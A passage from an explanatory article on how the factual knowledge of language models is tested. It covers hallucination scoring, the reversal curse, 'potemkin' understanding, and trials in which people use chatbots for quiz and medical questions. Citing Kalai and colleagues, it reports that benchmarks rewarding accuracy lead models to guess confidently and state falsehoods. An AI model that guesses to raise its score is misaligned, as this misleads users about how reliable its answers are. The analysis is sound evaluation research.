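In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. It says the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. At the start of November, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%, with a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54.

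This is almost exactly the case of models A and B. Going by their figures, Fable answered 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined the rest or got them only partly right. Carbon scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.54 points.

The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

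hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

For Fable 5.1 this rate is about 69%, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. A model that knows a lot can still have a high rate if it rarely declines the few questions it can't answer.

Leaked questions are unlikely to explain much of the ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes only part of the question set, as MMLU-CF does. When the new version came out, the scores of 86 models on the public and private parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

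### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that accuracy scores are one reason models state falsehoods. In their view, these falsehoods first arise in pretraining, because a model can't always tell a true statement from a plausible false one. These falsehoods persist because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

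The incentive follows from simple arithmetic. If a model's best guess has a chance q of being right and a wrong answer costs p points, guessing earns on average

q − (1 − q) × p,

which is more than the zero points for declining whenever q is greater than p / (1 + p). With no penalty, any chance at all is worth taking. SimpleQA Verified asks for the exact date on which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born in 1896. A model that knows only the year has one chance in 366 of guessing the day, and under accuracy scoring it should still guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

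Kalai and colleagues think a few more hallucination tests won't help while the most prominent benchmarks keep rewarding guesses, so they want the makers of those benchmarks to change the scoring. Giving some credit for uncertainty may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses WildBench, which rates replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. WildBench's rubric suggests that "I don't know" would still score lower than a fair answer with minor fabrications.

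A badly chosen penalty for wrong answers can produce odd rankings. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on their test and ranked fourth out of 36, though even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that halving the penalty might work better. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25, while one that declined everything would still score zero.

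The SimpleQA Verified results also raise doubts about how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. GPT-5 Mini declined 60% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 5%, although both came from the same company and were subject to the same leaderboards. So a developer can produce a cautious model if it chooses to. Kalai and colleagues could reply that GPT-5 Mini's caution lowered its accuracy to 17%, and that this penalty for declining is the incentive they object to.

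Accuracy is also arguably worth keeping as the score when the aim is to measure what a model knows. A blind guess at a short question almost never succeeds without multiple-choice options, so accuracy stays fairly close to the share of questions the model can answer. Subtracting points for wrong answers makes the score a better measure of how far to trust the model but a worse measure of how much it knows. A table with all three outcomes would let readers judge both.

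Artificial Analysis now counts both accuracy and a low hallucination rate in its overall index, with weights of 10% and 5%. A model that declines every question still gets a third of these points, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half of them wrong. But a company can now rise in the ranking by making its model guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) partly credits fewer hallucinations for Google's return to the top three laboratories.

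### Facts asked in reverse

Someone who has learned that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time" can usually name the director when given the title. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, including Barrington, and descriptions, then paired the two at random so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then fine-tuned models on sentences that always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others.

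When asked for the facts in the opposite order, the models were no more likely to give the right answer than a random one. The same weakness appeared with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

The result for real people could also arise because models do worse on obscure subjects in general, and far fewer documents mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer than Tom Cruise. The invented celebrities rule out that explanation, since every name was equally new. But those models learned the facts from a small amount of fine-tuning, which may not work the same way as pretraining.

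*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces much of the problem to how models are trained. Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, scored 0% on one version of the reversed task. GLM, which learns to fill in gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its accuracy by about 70 points. So not all language models share this weakness, though most chatbots are trained the way Llama is.

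In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain why more text doesn't solve the problem. A few facts appear very often, but most appear rarely. Writers have stated the capital of Australia in both orders many times, so a model can learn each order separately, but a rare fact may appear in only one. Training models on text in both its original and reversed order, while keeping names intact, greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

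Multiple-choice questions can hide a model's trouble recalling facts in reverse. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that models could often answer a reversed question when the options included the right name, but only if they had learned the fact with the name first.

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models that reason before answering have a way around the problem, at least for famous people. If asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, a model could list well-known actors and recall each one's mother, which puts the fact back in the order the model learned it. This would be much harder if the son were a village councillor, because the list of candidates would be too long.

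### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams written for people can test a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. They call it a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend, when a model gives answers that would show understanding in a person but then fails in a way that no person who understood the concept would.

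The researchers tested concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They first asked each model to define a concept, then to judge whether examples fit it, produce an example, or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After a correct definition, the average failure rate was 55% for judging examples and 40% each for producing and editing them. The 55% corresponds to about 27% wrong answers, because the researchers doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that 100% would mean pure guessing.

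The tasks also require different skills besides understanding. To write a line that rhymes, a model has to know how words sound, which a model trained on written tokens may not know even if it can define a rhyme. Many people can likewise define a sonnet without being able to write a good one. Failure to judge an existing example is better evidence of a gap in understanding, because the model only has to apply the definition it has just given. The rates are also for models such as GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced, so they don't show how often a 2026 model would fail.

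For a test of facts, the finding matters mainly when an exam asks for a definition but a user needs to apply the concept. For example, a model can earn the point by correctly defining a psychological bias, but a user may want to know whether a particular decision is an example of it.

### Short answers, mostly in English

Tests of obscure facts are also limited by the questions their makers chose. All of AA-Omniscience's questions are in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to other languages and cultures. PopQA and the FACTS recall test depend on Wikidata and Wikipedia, so they leave out facts recorded only in places like a local newspaper.

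Short questions also don't test the longer texts that chatbots mostly write. SimpleQA uses questions with a single short answer because these are easy to grade, and its paper leaves open whether a model that does well on them also gets its facts right in longer texts. If each statement in a 20-statement answer had a 95% chance of being true, and the errors were independent, only 36% of such answers would be free of errors. But a model writing a long answer can often leave out facts it is unsure of, which it can't do when asked about Matija Radović's 2017–18 season.

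## Trials in which people use the models

In the tests described so far, the model receives a complete question. Someone at home with a bad headache has to decide what to type, and may leave out a stiff neck because it doesn't seem related. The model then has to name the right condition from that description, and the person has to pick that condition out of the reply and believe it. A model can have the knowledge and fail to convey it at any of these steps, so some researchers run trials with people.

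### MMLU questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people discuss MMLU questions with a chatbot. They recruited 650 online workers in the United States for the main study and published 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilots. The 396 questions came from five MMLU subjects, three of them mathematics. All the questions had passed the MMLU-Redux review and a second check, so wrong answer keys explain little of the results below.

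Each person answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Some used the chatbot right away, while others first wrote down their own answer. Each right answer earned ten cents. The researchers disabled copying and pasting because someone with a real question usually doesn't have it on the screen to copy.

They also tested each model alone, collecting 50 answers per question with each method. In the letter-only method, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text method, it received the question and options without instructions and wrote whatever it liked, and GPT-4o then extracted the chosen option. The last column below is for people who went straight to the chatbot:

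| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone, letter only | GPT-4o alone, free text | People with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Average | 55% | 69% | 85% | 75% |

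On average, people scored 20 points higher with GPT-4o than without it, but 10 points lower than the model did alone when answering in free text. The model's letter-only scores in mathematics were low probably because it couldn't write out its working, so the benchmark's usual format understated its ability there. In conceptual physics, which comes closest to a test of knowledge, the model scored almost the same in both formats.

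GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points when the models answered alone to 9 points when people used them, or 5 points when the users had tried the question first. Someone using the benchmark to choose between the two models would still have picked the better one, but overestimated how much the choice mattered.

Averaged over both models and all five subjects, the letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 points, and the free-text score differed by 10. The model's free-text accuracy on a single question poorly predicted the accuracy of people using it, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if people with the model had been as accurate as the model alone, so the small number of answers per question can't explain the low correlation. A formula that also used people's accuracy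 without the model on each question raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

To find out why points were lost, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times but that people using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. These figures are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message wasn't a close rephrasing of the question. Many people asked something related but ambiguous, for example by omitting information needed to solve a mathematics problem. The ban on copying must have contributed to this, since pasting in the whole question would have come close to repeating the free-text test.

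*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data and concluded, more optimistically, that people and models achieve more together than either does alone. It put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71% and Llama's at 39%, which match the letter-only scores. Over the same 396 questions, the models' free-text scores are about 87% and 64%, and people using GPT-4o scored about 78%. The claim that people using GPT-4o outperformed the model alone therefore depends on the letter-only format, which ordinary users never see.

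They also found, regardless of that choice, that the people who did best alone did not always do best with a model, and that people who were better at inferring what knowledge the model had benefited more from it. A trial's result therefore depends partly on who takes part.

### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people judge symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

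Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about everyday health problems. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

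When the models received the full scenario and answered the questions themselves, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, but did significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

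The scoring may exaggerate the 60-point gap on conditions because it didn't penalise wrong entries. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances of a match.

The transcripts show roughly where the correct answers were lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, or about 69% on average. About 26 points were therefore lost because the model didn't name a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between its reply and the user's final answer. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, users kept the right condition only about half the time the chatbot named it.

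People had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 38.7% were on it, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

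### What exams and simulated patients predicted

The researchers also gave the three models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions, and in 26 it was also higher than their success rate for level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

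The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, but the exam had only six questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. A score of 80% on ten questions has a standard error of about 13 points, so sampling error could have hidden a real correlation.

Trials with people are slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to have a second model play the patient, which Bean and colleagues tried with GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users.

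Chang and colleagues had more success simulating users after training GPT-4o on real conversations from their study. On new questions, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But Llama's free-text score alone already had a correlation of 0.61 with real users' accuracy, so the trained simulator was only slightly better than testing the model without users.

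### How much of the gap is missing knowledge

A user may go wrong because they left something out, the model answered badly, or the model lacked the knowledge. Only the last of these counts against a benchmark as a test of knowledge. Missing knowledge explains very little of the gap in naming conditions, since the same models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. The exam scores were therefore a fair guide to the models' knowledge of these conditions. Adam Mahdi, whose lab ran the trial, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

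Even without users, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so much of the shortfall on this task comes from the models themselves. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on whether each of 45 written cases called for emergency care, other medical care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, got 74% right, and newer models were no better overall. The problem may be a lack of judgement rather than of facts, since a model can describe pneumonia correctly and still be wrong about whether a patient needs urgent care.

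Researchers can isolate the effect of the conversation by changing how a model conducts it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots based on Gemini. One was an ordinary chatbot that let the user lead. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. A chatbot was counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a healthcare provider. The two chatbots that asked standard medical-history questions reached 77.5% accuracy, and the two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

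So a model can recover much of what users leave out if its developer makes it prompt them for details. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than the conclusion each person drew from it. In the UK trial, people lost the right answer more often after the model had named it than before, and better questioning may not prevent those later losses.

Without such instructions, models may stop asking too soon. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), language models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, although the physicians used 40% fewer turns. One model stopped after five turns and got 25% right. The physicians may also have known more about such difficult cases, so we can't attribute the whole gap to poor questioning.

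*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what most medical benchmarks skip, the work of deciding which symptoms matter and describing them clearly. Somebody has already done this work for an exam case, but a patient's first message may be incomplete, misspelled and wrongly reassuring.

### Trials with newer models

Trials take so long that their models are old by the time the results appear. The UK trial ran from August to October 2024, and companies have since replaced all the models in it and in ChatBench. A larger trial on self-diagnosis, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people but finished in July 2025. The ordinary chatbot in the Fitbit study, published in May 2026, was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Bean and colleagues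 acknowledge that newer models than those in the UK trial would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. It is still unknown how well the public would do with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Trials published in 2026 include some large gains, mostly among people with training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and zero. Medical students know better than most patients which findings to mention and how to judge the reply. In the small pilot described in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, however, teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate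 in simulated emergencies than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer. The researchers suspect poor prompts and too much trust in the model, but they didn't measure the quality of the prompts.

The gap between a model alone and a person using it has closed in at least some tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models got about 17% of very hard biology tasks right, against 5% for novices with only the internet, and those with models often approached or beat the models' own scores. That study used written and coding tasks, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. There, access to models did not help them complete the main sequence of tasks, though it did help them grow cells. So few people in either group completed the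 sequence that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The researchers think novices may have had trouble getting the models to perform as well as they could.

Many participants in the UK trial ignored correct suggestions, but trusting a model more would not necessarily solve the problem, because people can also accept wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians without telling them in advance that the model would be wrong on some questions. Its help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on its wrong answers. Riedl and Weidmann found a similar pattern in an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received written advice from an AI system and couldn't ask it questions. On every question where the advice was wrong, people who received it did worse than people working alone.
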